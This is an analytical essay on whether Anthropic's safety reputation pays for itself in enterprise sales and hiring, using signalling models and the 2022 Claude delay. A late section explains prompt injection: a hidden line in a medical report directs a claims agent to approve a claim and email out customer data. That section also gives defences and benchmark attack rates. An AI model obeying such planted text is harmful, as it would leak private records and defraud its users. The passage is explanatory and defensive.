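# Safety reputation as a commercial asset: Anthropic's enterprise sales and researcher recruitment

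## The claim that safety pays for itself

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of large language models: AI systems that read and write text and computer code. Since its founding in 2021 it has presented itself as more careful about the dangers of AI than its competitors, and it has sometimes held back products on those grounds. Its leaders also say that this care is good for business. Some critics accept that and draw an unflattering conclusion from it, roughly as follows:

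1. A safety reputation, meaning what customers, recruits and investors believe about how careful a company is with AI, wins business customers.
2. The same reputation makes researchers cheaper to hire and keep, since many of them want to work somewhere careful.
3. So restraint, meaning a decision to forgo or delay a sale, release, use or training run for safety reasons, may earn back what it costs.
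4. A company that cared only about money would then show restraint too. So restraint alone cannot show that a company is sincere, in the sense of valuing safety for its own sake.

Even if every step of this argument holds, Anthropic may still be sincere. Outsiders would only lose one way of telling, which is less than some critics would like to prove. The argument also depends mostly on the claim that restraint earns back its cost, and whether it does depends on the amounts involved. A good reputation could bring in some customers and save some salary but still earn Anthropic much less than a product it withheld would have. Customers might also be rewarding Anthropic for something largely unrelated to restraint, in which case it could abandon restraint without losing them.

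### The company and its policy

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, that Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president for research when he and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020. Dario became Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president and oversees the commercial side.

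Accounts of why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI differ in emphasis. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, writes that they worried OpenAI was putting too much emphasis on commercial products over safety. In a talk at Stanford's business school, published as a transcript by McDowell (2026), Daniela Amodei prefers to say that they were running towards something. Dario Amodei told Kahn that at the start "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money". If that is right, the founders did not pick safety as a sales strategy. But this rests only on his own account, and it doesn't explain why the company has kept its emphasis on safety since it began making money.

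The founders set Anthropic up as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, gives the purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the board, while the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. This structure legally allows the people in charge to sacrifice profit, but leaves them to decide how often to do so.

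Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from enterprise customers, which use AI in their own work or build it into their products. The drug maker Novo Nordisk, for example, uses Claude to compile clinical trial reports. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives that figure for the first half of 2026 alone, and reports 5,300 employees at the end of September, up from the roughly 2,300 that Kahn counted the previous December. Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue over the first nine months, so the opinion of a few big buyers matters a good deal. Shares began trading on 19 November. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) describes the offering as the largest in history. It raised $81.3 billion, and for part of the first day of trading the market valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion.

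Anthropic's best-known safety commitment is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) from September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the original design as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, such as enough biological skill to help someone make a weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Each set of safeguards had a numbered AI Safety Level. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company summed up the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Managers hoped that the policy would lead staff to treat safeguards as a condition of any launch and that competitors would adopt something similar.

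The company has revised the policy several times, including a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. Anthropic had put its level 3 safeguards into effect in May 2025, including automatic filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content. In a remark accompanying the rewrite, it judged that it had done so "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but added that this might not remain true at higher levels. Because the company's promise has been affordable so far, an outsider can infer fairly little about what it would do with an expensive one.

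### Four things that "safety" can mean

Daniela Amodei said at Stanford that the term "AI safety" had become overloaded, and she has a point. An outsider could interpret the claim that Anthropic is the safe choice in at least four ways.

The claim could be about data protection, meaning that what people type into Claude stays private. In The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026), Amodei says Claude carries no advertising partly because such conversations are personal. Or the claim could be about reliable output, meaning that the model follows instructions and does not make things up. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, had this in mind when she told Kahn that customers ask, "Does the model do what you asked it to do?"

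Safety also includes resistance to misuse. Anthropic runs separate AI models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers, and it employs a team to investigate suspicious accounts. Kahn reports that this team caught Chinese hackers using Claude to get into infrastructure networks in Vietnam. Finally, safety includes restraint over catastrophic risk. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training the first Claude but kept it in internal testing, partly because Dario Amodei feared setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Perrigo thinks the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

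These are worth separating because different people suffer when each one fails. A hospital whose records leak, or a bank whose chatbot invents a figure, bears much of the damage, so it has an ordinary motive to pay for prevention. An epidemic engineered with a model's help would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from Anthropic. Misuse falls between these cases. A retailer does not want strangers tricking its own chatbot into insulting people, but it has much less reason to care what other customers do with Claude. Some customers want what the rules forbid. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies.

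People regularly use evidence about one of the four to support another. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that the firm's clients in finance and health care had pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt that Claude was more secure. Kahn adds that public safety benchmarks support their view. But "secure" might mean that Claude keeps records confidential or that it is hard to manipulate, and a benchmark that counts how often a model refuses dangerous requests doesn't measure confidentiality. Daniela Amodei also moved between senses of safety at Stanford. Asked what safety meant, she listed chemical and biological weapons first. When the interviewer then asked about the tension between safety and revenue, her first example was that no business wants Claude to hallucinate (state falsehoods) more. She is right, but a customer who wants fewer falsehoods won't necessarily reward Anthropic for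 withholding a model.

Some safety research is still commercially useful, since training a model to act on its developers' intentions probably helps it both obey customers and refuse terrorists. Buyers also can't easily inspect how an AI company handles their data, so they may treat visible caution about catastrophes as a clue to how careful the company is in general. That caution would then bring the company a commercial return (extra sales, cheaper hiring or cheaper capital), even among customers who never think about catastrophes.

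Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, does not think the clue is any good. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she objects that Anthropic has concentrated on possible future catastrophes at the expense of the harm AI does now, including ordinary chatbot errors.

### What the leaders say

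Jack Clark, a co-founder who then led policy, made the boldest version of the claim. He told Perrigo in 2024 that the company's essential bet was that "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money". Dario Amodei was a little more guarded with Kahn at the end of 2025, citing "synergies" between safety work and the models enterprises want because "businesses value trust and reliability". He also defended selling to businesses, arguing that a company that depends on consumers' attention has an incentive to make its product addictive, and that one with business customers mostly avoids that incentive.

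Daniela Amodei said at Stanford that most businesses "are not looking to have models that are unsafe", and that "it's actually really good for business to be safe". She thought that, until recently, the aims of safety and business had coincided completely.

Anthropic's leaders have said less about recruitment, but they have suggested that the company's values help there too. In an interview for TIME's *The Leadership Brief*, Dario Amodei described a scheme that let employees give up to 25% of their shares to charity, with the company matching the gift. He said that to people who value that, "our stock grants look like a better deal". The same idea appears in the S-1 as a warning. Nolan notes that many employees joined for the safety mission, and that Anthropic told investors to expect lower morale and departures if those people come to feel that it isn't living up to its values.

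In February 2026, however, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that safety made business harder for Anthropic. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company was under incredible commercial pressure and made things "even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff". He thought Anthropic did more safety work than other companies. Amodei had hinted at the same view in Perrigo's article, which also reports Clark's bet, when he complained of a market in which companies profit from taking risks and lose by acting responsibly.

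Anthropic cannot claim that the same safety decision both pays for itself and is a burden. Safety work that brings in more than it costs is hardly a burden, and Anthropic deserves no special credit for doing it. If the work is a burden, doing it is some evidence of the company's motives, but then safety is not paying for itself.

Anthropic's claim that safety pays for itself is probably most fairly read as applying to some decisions and not others. Work that makes Claude more reliable could easily pay for itself, while withholding a model loses money. Daniela Amodei came close to saying so when she told a Stanford audience that a new tension had appeared as models grew more capable. Her example was the Mythos class of models, which Anthropic held back from general release because of what attackers might do with them. Customers wanted access, and she called telling them to wait "uncomfortable".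 Restraint can also put off customers who had no interest in the product at issue. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases.

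Anthropic's leaders may also adjust their remarks to the audience, since they have a reason to play down sacrifice when selling shares and to play it up when recruiting idealists. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows the company closely, thought that the prospectus understated the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The leaders' remarks therefore mainly show what they want people to believe, and the size of the return has to be estimated from evidence about sales, pay and share prices.

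### Who uses the argument, and for what

Critics who use this claim usually have safety-washing in mind, which means presenting a company as safer or more safety-minded than it is. Khlaaf says Anthropic marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a Tech Trenches newsletter essay about the 2026 rewrite of the RSP, makes the charge in its title. The host of a Council on Foreign Relations event also raised the suspicion, telling Dario Amodei that a cynic would call the company's talk of mission "all marketing" and asking for examples to the contrary.

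David Sacks, as the White House's adviser on AI, made a similar accusation, alleging that Anthropic exaggerates dangers to win regulation that it is better placed than its rivals to comply with. But any profit would then come from the regulation, even if no customer or recruit cared about safety, so evidence about sales and hiring can't do much to confirm or refute the accusation. Amodei had rejected an earlier version of it when he spoke to Perrigo.

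Supporters welcome the same premise. They argue that if careful companies earn more, careless ones will have to copy them, and the public will get safer AI whatever the companies' motives. Amodei told Perrigo that he wanted an industry in which everyone has an incentive to do the right thing. From that point of view, even a company that imitates Anthropic's caution insincerely counts as a success.

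A company that is careful only because caution is profitable has no reason to continue once the profit disappears, and what its leaders value then matters a great deal. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, raised this problem in 2024, when the RSP and its imitators were still new. He told Perrigo that the companies had built a process that "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive", and he wanted governments to set the thresholds instead.

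## When giving up revenue shows sincerity, and when it does not

Strait worried about what AI companies will do once caution stops being profitable. Outsiders can't see that in advance, so they must infer it from what a company does now. Economists have a standard model of this kind of inference, originally about job applicants.

### Spence's job market

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence imagines an employer who can see how much education applicants have, but can't tell how productive they are until some time after hiring them. Some applicants produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. Education teaches nothing useful in this example, but it comes more easily to the more productive applicants. Getting y units of education costs them y/2 in money and effort, and costs the others y.

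Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y\*, and 1 to anyone with less. Nobody has a reason to get more than y\* or to stop partway, so each applicant chooses between y\* and none. A less productive applicant ends up with 2 − y\* with the education and 1 without it, so they skip it if y\* is more than 1. A productive applicant ends up with 2 − y\*/2 with the education and 1 without it, so they get it if y\* is less than 2. If y\* is 1.5, education would leave the less productive applicant with 0.5 and the productive one with 1.25, so only the productive one gets it. The employer then always guesses correctly who is productive. Economists call this outcome separating because the two groups act differently.

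In a pooling outcome, everyone acts alike. Suppose half the applicants belong to each group, and the employer pays the average, 1.5, to people who meet an education requirement and 1 to people who don't. If the requirement is below 0.5, everyone meets it because each applicant would lose by dropping out, so the employer learns nothing about any of them from their education.

Spence also notes that if education does make people more productive, and the gain is large compared with the cost, everyone will get a lot of it and it may stop working as a signal. Restraint could stop working as a signal for the same reason if it earned enough money, which is very close to the critics' argument about Anthropic.

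Spence's applicants enter the market once or rarely, so they don't build up a reputation for signalling honestly. AI companies are few and have to keep dealing with the same customers and staff, so even an insincere company has something to lose by misbehaving later. The simple model below does not include this effect.

### A model of restraint

Suppose a company is deciding whether to hold back a product. Restraint costs it k in lost sales and anything else it gives up. It also brings in a commercial return, r, from customers, recruits and investors who approve, and any company that shows restraint gets the same return. A sincere company also values the safety benefit for its own sake, at v, meaning that it would pay up to v for that benefit alone. An insincere company puts no value on it. Then:

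- the sincere company restrains itself if r + v is at least k;
- the insincere company restrains itself if r is at least k.

Restraint therefore distinguishes a sincere company from an insincere one only when k is more than r and no more than r + v. In the three cases below, restraint costs $100 million (k) and a sincere company values it at $60 million (v).

| Return (r) | Sincere company | Insincere company | Result |
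|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | Releases (30 + 60 is less than 100) | Releases | Pooling: neither holds back |
| $50 million | Holds back (50 + 60 is more than 100) | Releases | Separating |
| $120 million | Holds back | Holds back | Pooling: both hold back |

In the separating case, the sincere company loses $50 million by holding back. Restraint has to lose money to show sincerity, because an insincere company would copy any restraint that made money. When the return is $120 million, the sincere company profits by $20 million. It would still have held back at a loss, but outsiders cannot see that.

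In the first case, the company really would give up $60 million for safety, but it still releases the product because holding back would cost a net $70 million (k − r). A release shows only that the company valued restraint at less than k − r, while holding back shows that it valued restraint at k − r or more. Critics are therefore wrong to treat every Anthropic release as proof of insincerity.

Sincerity also comes in degrees, so it is often more useful to ask how much money a company has shown it will give up for safety. A company that gave up a net $50 million has shown that it values safety at $50 million or more, but it might not be willing to give up $5 billion.

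A company may also find that every sacrifice it could make is either too small or too large to show sincerity. Spence points out that if education came only in units of one and three, no productive applicant could use it to stand out, because one unit would cost too little to deter imitators and three would cost more than the higher wage is worth. Similarly, a content filter may be cheap enough for any AI company to adopt, while shelving a flagship model could cost more than even a sincere company would accept.

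### How far one act should change someone's mind

Outsiders don't know k, r or v. At best, they can estimate how likely sincere and insincere companies would each be to hold back, then compare the two estimates using Bayes' rule to work out how much to change their minds.

Imagine 200 AI companies, 100 of them sincere, so an observer starts out 50% confident that any given one is sincere. Sincere companies hold back 90% of the time. If insincere companies hold back 30% of the time, then 120 companies hold back, 90 of them sincere, and the observer's confidence in a company that holds back rises to 75%. If insincere companies hold back 80% of the time, perhaps because restraint is usually profitable, then 170 companies hold back, still with 90 sincere, and confidence rises only to 53%.

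A long record of cheap restraint is only limited evidence that a company is sincere. Even if each decision counted as separate evidence, the company would need ten cheap decisions to earn as much confidence as one costly decision provides. The cheap decisions probably wouldn't be separate evidence, because whatever made one of them profitable would tend to make the others profitable too.

In the second case, only 10 sincere and 20 insincere companies don't hold back, so an outsider's estimate of the chance that such a company is sincere falls from 50% to 33%. This drop is much larger than the three points a company gains by holding back. When restraint is normally profitable, outsiders should focus more on the companies that don't show it.

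### The cost to an impostor

A more painful sacrifice can seem like stronger proof of sincerity. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar idea about animals, the handicap principle, which holds that their signals are honest because they are wasteful. On this view, a peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to survive despite carrying it.

*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) shows mathematically that honest signals need not be wasteful. In its simplest example, an animal can advertise any quality up to its true quality without losing anything, but dies if it advertises more. The penalty for exaggerating keeps every animal honest, so none of them incurs it. Sparrows come fairly close to this. A male's black bib indicates how well he fights and takes very few resources to grow, but other sparrows attack birds that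 fight less well than their bibs indicate.

The later paper *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* presents a model in which an honest signal can even benefit the animal that sends it. *The Handicap Principle*, a later review of how Zahavi's idea became accepted, describes the idea as an erroneous hypothesis in its subtitle.

How well giving up revenue shows an AI company's sincerity depends on how much lower the net cost is for a sincere company than for an insincere one. In the model, restraint costs k, earns back r, and is worth a further v to a sincere company. The net cost is therefore k − r for an insincere company and k − r − v for a sincere one, a difference of v. Giving up $1 billion of sales reveals nothing if any company would have expected to earn it back. But if restraint costs $55 million, earns nothing, and is worth $60 million to a sincere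 company, only a sincere company would hold back. Restraint is then good evidence of sincerity, even though the sincere company found the decision easy. Whether Anthropic's leaders agonised over a decision is therefore mostly irrelevant to whether it shows sincerity.

This also exposes a gap in the critics' argument. The model gives both companies the same return, but an insincere company might earn less from the same restraint, for instance because its own staff notice the insincerity and leave or talk to reporters. Suppose restraint costs $100 million, and would earn a sincere company $120 million but an insincere one only $70 million. Restraint would then be profitable for the sincere company, but an insincere one would lose money by copying it. So critics have to show that restraint would be profitable for an insincere company in Anthropic's position, as well as for Anthropic itself.

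Peacocks signal with tails that are a burden to grow and carry, while sparrows signal with bibs of dark feathers that take little effort to grow. Lachmann and colleagues explain the difference by what other birds can check. A sparrow can test a rival's bib by starting a fight, but a peahen can't check a male's genes until long after she has chosen him. For similar reasons, Anthropic doesn't need to sacrifice anything to convince customers that Claude follows instructions, because they can test it. Nobody can test beforehand whether the company would withhold a dangerous model that could earn it a great deal of money, so outsiders have more need of costly signals in that case, meaning actions that a company with other motives would find too expensive.

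### What the company expected

A company has to decide before it knows what restraint will earn, so r in the model must be the return it expected at the time. If it expected $50 million from an act of restraint that cost $100 million, and customers later rewarded it with $300 million, it was still willing to make a sacrifice. If it expected $120 million from the same act and got $10 million, it made a bad investment, and the loss is not evidence of good motives.

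How much sincerity a company shows by giving up revenue depends on how much it expected to earn. A company that turns down a product it expected to earn $10 million hasn't shown that it would give up billions, even if the product would have earned billions.

Neither side of the argument about Anthropic can rely on results alone, because its success with businesses in 2026 and its missed opportunities don't show whether it expected to gain or lose from its earlier restraint. Forecasts and messages from the time would be much better evidence than what executives remember, but outsiders rarely see them.

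Managers who have seen restraint attract customers or staff will probably expect it to do so again. Other things being equal, a company's early sacrifices should therefore be better evidence of its motives than later ones.

### When the reward depends on being believed

So far r has been a fixed number, but in practice some of it depends on what people conclude from the restraint. Spence describes the job market as a loop in which employers' beliefs determine wages, wages determine who gets an education, and the results of hiring change employers' beliefs. Belief in a company's sincerity can feed back in much the same way.

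Suppose that restraint costs a company $100 million and brings a return of $160 million if everyone is certain the company is sincere. The return is proportional to how sure people are, so it falls to $80 million if they are only half sure. Suppose also that half of all companies are sincere, and that sincere companies always show restraint.

If no insincere company held back, people would be certain that any company that did was sincere. The return would be the full $160 million, and insincere companies would want to imitate. If all of them did, confidence would fall to 50% and the return to $80 million, which is too little to cover the cost. The market settles where imitation just breaks even, which happens when 60% of insincere companies hold back. People are then 62.5% confident that a company holding back is sincere, and the return is 62.5% of $160 million, or $100 million, which equals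 the cost.

Restraint is weaker evidence of sincerity when people will pay more for apparent sincerity. If the full reward rises to $200 million or more, every insincere company imitates restraint, so seeing it leaves the belief that a company is sincere at 50%. If the reward falls to $90 million, no insincere company imitates it, and restraint proves sincerity.

Amodei wants every company to have an incentive to be careful, which is a little awkward for Anthropic. If that happens, restraint will be profitable for all of them, and Anthropic will find it harder to show that it is different. The public would probably still be better off on balance.

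The feedback matters only where people care about motives. A bank that wants fewer errors will pay a careful supplier just as much even if some careful suppliers are insincere. A researcher who wants colleagues with the same fears about AI has more reason to care about sincerity. Imitation is therefore more likely to weaken the reward in recruitment than in sales.

### Four kinds of costly signal

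In October 2023 CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, published *Decoding Intentions*, a report on how governments and AI companies can make their intentions believable. Helen Toner, one of its three authors, was on OpenAI's board at the time. The report divides costly signals into four kinds. Patell and Guest (2026) use the same four in *Demonstrating Restraint*, and distinguish them by when the sender bears the loss and whether the loss depends on what the sender does later.

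| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the price? | An example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often bit by bit | No | Continuing checks on AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can earn some of it back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

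CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender loses something if it backs down. That definition fits tying hands well, but a company that has built a testing facility has spent the money whether or not it backs down. Sunk and installment costs can only work as education does in Spence's model, by being too expensive for a sender with other motives.

The four-way division comes from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), a study of international relations. Quek's experiments found that each mechanism could make a sender more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low.

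Patell and Guest are sceptical that sunk and installment costs would let the United States reassure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. They argue that a government with aggressive plans would gladly accept such costs, because it has the most to gain from being left alone until it is strong enough. The stakes are lower for a company, but the reasoning partly applies. An insincere company could be careful while it needed trust, money and staff, and stop once it was far enough ahead. In the model, its r would then include the profits from misbehaving later, and could be larger than a sincere company's.

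A promise can deter this if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. Anthropic tried to bind itself with the original RSP. Axios reports that the February 2026 rewrite rolled back the commitment to pause training (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

### The delayed first release of Claude

CSET's main example of an AI company sending a costly signal is Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022. CSET classes the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up future revenue that it could not recover. It also says that Anthropic wanted to encourage responsible norms in the industry, and was not trying to make up the loss by winning a larger share of the market later.

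Anthropic first explained the delay in print in March 2023, in *Core views on AI safety*. According to this account, the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. By the time of the account, it had begun to offer Claude to the public because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Amodei has since put more emphasis on his fear of starting a race. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that the delay lasted roughly six months and had "real commercial consequences", but set the company's culture. In podcast remarks in February 2026, reported by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI as a result. He thinks the delay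 probably gained the world a few months.

To judge whether Anthropic expected restraint to be the more expensive choice in 2022, outsiders need estimates of k and r. They can't rely on CSET's account of the motive, because the motive is what they are trying to infer from the delay.

The cost people quote relies mostly on hindsight. ChatGPT hadn't yet shown how many people wanted a chatbot, and Amodei has said that the founders began with no idea of how they would make money. A company of about 50 people might also have struggled to serve millions of users. The expected cost was therefore probably well below the billions of dollars Perrigo mentions, but it wasn't trivial. Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring Anthropic fame and fortune, and that the staff who worked on Claude were in awe of it.

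The expected return on the delay is harder to estimate. Anthropic had no large base of business customers to impress, but some of its earliest money came from investors with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members were among the first to worry about catastrophes from AI. A founder who wanted more of their money might well have wanted to look careful. Perrigo reports that the delay made Amodei more credible to many in the AI safety community, and an insincere founder could have foreseen some of that benefit.

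Even so, most small companies with an unusually good product and much richer competitors would have launched it. If an insincere company in that position would have waited about 30% of the time, which is only a guess, then the delay should make an undecided observer about 75% confident that the company was sincere, as in the earlier example. The delay is decent evidence about the people who ran Anthropic in 2022, whether or not they meant to impress anyone. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* points out that not every signal is intentional.

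Anthropic's earlier decision to wait is weaker evidence about the company today. Patell and Guest warn that a signal can lose its value when the sender's aims change, because new people take over or the same people come to want different things. Dario Amodei still runs Anthropic, but the company is about a hundred times larger, and waiting now costs far more.

People who dealt with Anthropic early on also disagree about whether the delay was ever a policy. Some of them, reportedly including an early investor, understood from its leaders that it would build the most advanced models for research but release only second-best ones. Employees have since described this as a priority at the time, not a commitment. *Core views on AI safety* is consistent with both accounts. It says Anthropic generally kept its capabilities research private to avoid speeding up progress, and it links Claude's release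 to the narrowing gap between Claude and the public state of the art. But its passage on the delay contains no promise to stay behind competitors.

The disagreement became important in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3, which Perrigo describes as by some measures the most capable AI system then available to the public. If staying second was a promise, Anthropic broke it, and people who trusted that promise should trust the next one less. If it was only a priority, Anthropic broke no promise, but the 2022 delay is then evidence about only one decision. Amodei's phrase "one-time overhang" fits the second reading better. Staying second is also easy for a company that is already behind, so Anthropic's conduct between ChatGPT and Claude 3 is weak evidence of how firmly it held the policy.

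### How easily a company can fake it

The model assumes that outsiders can recognise restraint. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, is more concerned with cases where they can't. Rosenstock uses "beneficence signalling" to mean any way AI developers can show that their technology and methods are good for society, from statements of principle to outside audits. One of the main questions about any such signal is how hard it is to fake. A statement of ethical principles is very easy to fake, and Rosenstock argues that it can work as a signal only if it reliably accompanies ethical behaviour.

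Delays are fairly easy to fake too. From outside, a model withheld for safety looks much like one that is late, unreliable or too expensive to run. A company that was going to wait anyway gives up almost nothing by calling the wait a safety measure. In the model, k is then close to zero, so an insincere company would do it for even a small return. In the earlier examples, by contrast, insincere companies really did hold something back, and only their motives differed.

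Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude was probably not fake in this sense. The company had a working model, and ChatGPT's success soon afterwards suggests there was a market for one. Still, most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which explained the delay only after chatbots had become valuable and it had begun to offer its own.

Making signals more expensive would deter insincere companies from sending them, but Rosenstock notes that expensive signals may be incompatible with success in a competitive market. In the separating example above, the sincere company loses $50 million every time it holds back. It needs another source of money to keep doing so, and competitors that don't hold back may eventually replace it. Rosenstock also warns that a signal can lose its meaning once companies know what they will get for sending it. If customers began to reward delays, for example, companies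 would have a reason to announce more of them, even for products that were ready.

Some evidence is harder to fake because outsiders can inspect it. Amodei's first example at the Council on Foreign Relations was mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to work out what happens inside an AI model. According to CFR's transcript, he said that Anthropic kept a team on it for four years while it had no commercial value, and published all of the results so that others could benefit. Anyone can read the papers, so Anthropic plainly did the work, and competitors can use the results. But a research team costs far less than withholding a leading product, and published research may help attract scientists, so an insincere company could also have had reasons to fund it.

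## Why companies buy from Anthropic, and what safety has to do with it

Business customers supply most of Anthropic's revenue, so they are probably where its caution could bring in the most money. But a big company buys software through several departments, and each tends to care about a different kind of safety. Following one purchase through those departments shows where Anthropic's caution could affect whether the company buys.

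### One purchase, from questionnaire to renewal

Suppose a health insurer wants to use Claude to read claims and draft replies. The work involves medical records, so the insurer's security team first sends Anthropic a questionnaire about data protection. The team wants to know where Anthropic will store the records, who can read them, how long it will keep them and whether it will train models on them.

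Anthropic can answer some of a buyer's questions with certificates, such as a SOC 2 report, which is an outside auditor's account of a supplier's security controls. The other large AI companies can produce similar documents, so buyers are more likely to rule out a small start-up at this stage than to find a difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Some buyers avoid much of this review by getting Claude through Amazon's cloud service, which they have already approved.

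Security teams sometimes ask about more than storage. When nCino, which makes software for banks, compared AI suppliers, one of its first questions was "what does their trust and security policy and framing look like?" The executive who recalled this thought Anthropic was ahead of the competition. The remark appears in a sales sheet from when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was current, and Anthropic chose which customers to quote in it.

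The insurer's lawyers then work out who pays if something goes wrong. Claude might be acting as an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as sending emails or making payments, and promise a customer a payout that the policy doesn't cover. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it was unclear when an agent's actions could legally bind the organisation using it, or whether contractual limits on liability would hold. Anthropic also warned that human reviewers might not be able to keep up with the agents. A model that makes fewer mistakes and is harder to trick reduces this risk, so both qualities matter a good deal to the lawyers.

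Data protection can come up again at this stage. Mowshowitz lists data retention problems with Anthropic's Fable models among the reasons the company struggled against its rivals in the third quarter of 2026. Keeping customers' text for longer makes it easier for an AI company to investigate misuse, but this safety measure can lose it customers such as hospitals and insurers, which may not want their text kept at all.

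Next, the insurer tries Claude and a cheaper rival on 500 old claims. Suppose Claude gets 30 wrong, the rival gets 45 wrong, and each mistake costs $200 to fix. Claude's fewer mistakes save the insurer $3,000, or $6 a claim, so Claude is the better choice unless it costs over $6 more per claim. Reliability usually decides this stage. Resistance to misuse also matters if the insurer has someone attack the system during the trial, but it can count against Claude if a filter blocks a legitimate claim about a poisoning.

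Buyers can address these concerns in their contracts. In *Anthropic Doubles Down On Agentic For The Enterprise*, Forrester, which advises companies on technology, recommends that buyers define liability for what agents do by themselves, get a guarantee that the supplier won't train on their data, and make sure they can leave without losing the workflows they have built. It also tells them to watch how suppliers behave under pressure, which is the closest any of the advice here comes to a reason for caring about restraint. Forrester published this advice just after Anthropic had loosened some safeguards and refused two military uses of its models. The reason it gave for watching suppliers was long-term platform risk, especially where national control of technology and regulatory compliance are at stake.

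At renewal, few customers leave, but many divide their work among several suppliers. In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders at companies building AI applications. Only 11% had switched suppliers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. But Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of businesses that pay Anthropic or OpenAI pay both. The insurer could keep its contract with Anthropic and still move most of its claims to a rival.

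None of these stages depends directly on Anthropic's restraint over catastrophic risk, but its marketers evidently thought that restraint could help. In the sales sheet, they presented the RSP as a source of ethical guidelines for a customer's own AI strategy and promised that the company's safety work would mean fewer public relations crises and a lower chance of fines. This may well reassure a buyer, but the insurer's staff have no particular reason to ask whether Anthropic would delay a model that could help someone build a weapon.

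### How safety research can improve the product

Prompt injection is probably the clearest case of safety research helping to sell Claude. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. A fraudster might send the insurer a medical report with a line telling the agent to approve the claim and email the customer list to an outside address. The line is in tiny white type, so the claims handler doesn't see it, but the agent still reads it.

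The attack can work because a language model receives the user's request and the document's contents as one stream of text. Ordinary software can keep commands and data strictly apart, but a model has to infer which sentences are instructions to follow. The danger grows with the agent's powers. If the attack succeeds, a chatbot may write something silly, but an agent with access to email can send out medical records.

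Developers can reduce the risk by training the model on thousands of hostile documents, written by hand or by another model trained to do so, and rewarding it for finishing the user's task and ignoring the planted instructions. A separate model can scan incoming documents for attacks. The customer can also limit the damage by requiring a person to approve payments or messages to strangers.

Safety researchers have reasons to work on this problem even if nobody buys the result. An AI system that obeys whoever wrote to it last isn't under its developers' control, and whose instructions it should follow is a basic question in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Searching for inputs that make a model misbehave is also a standard method in research on more serious dangers.

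When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a comparison with rival models on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. A single attack succeeded about 5% of the time against Opus 4.5 and about 12.5% against both OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. With ten attempts, attackers succeeded roughly 34% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 60% against the other two. All three companies have since replaced these models, so the figures show how large an advantage can be but not which company leads now.

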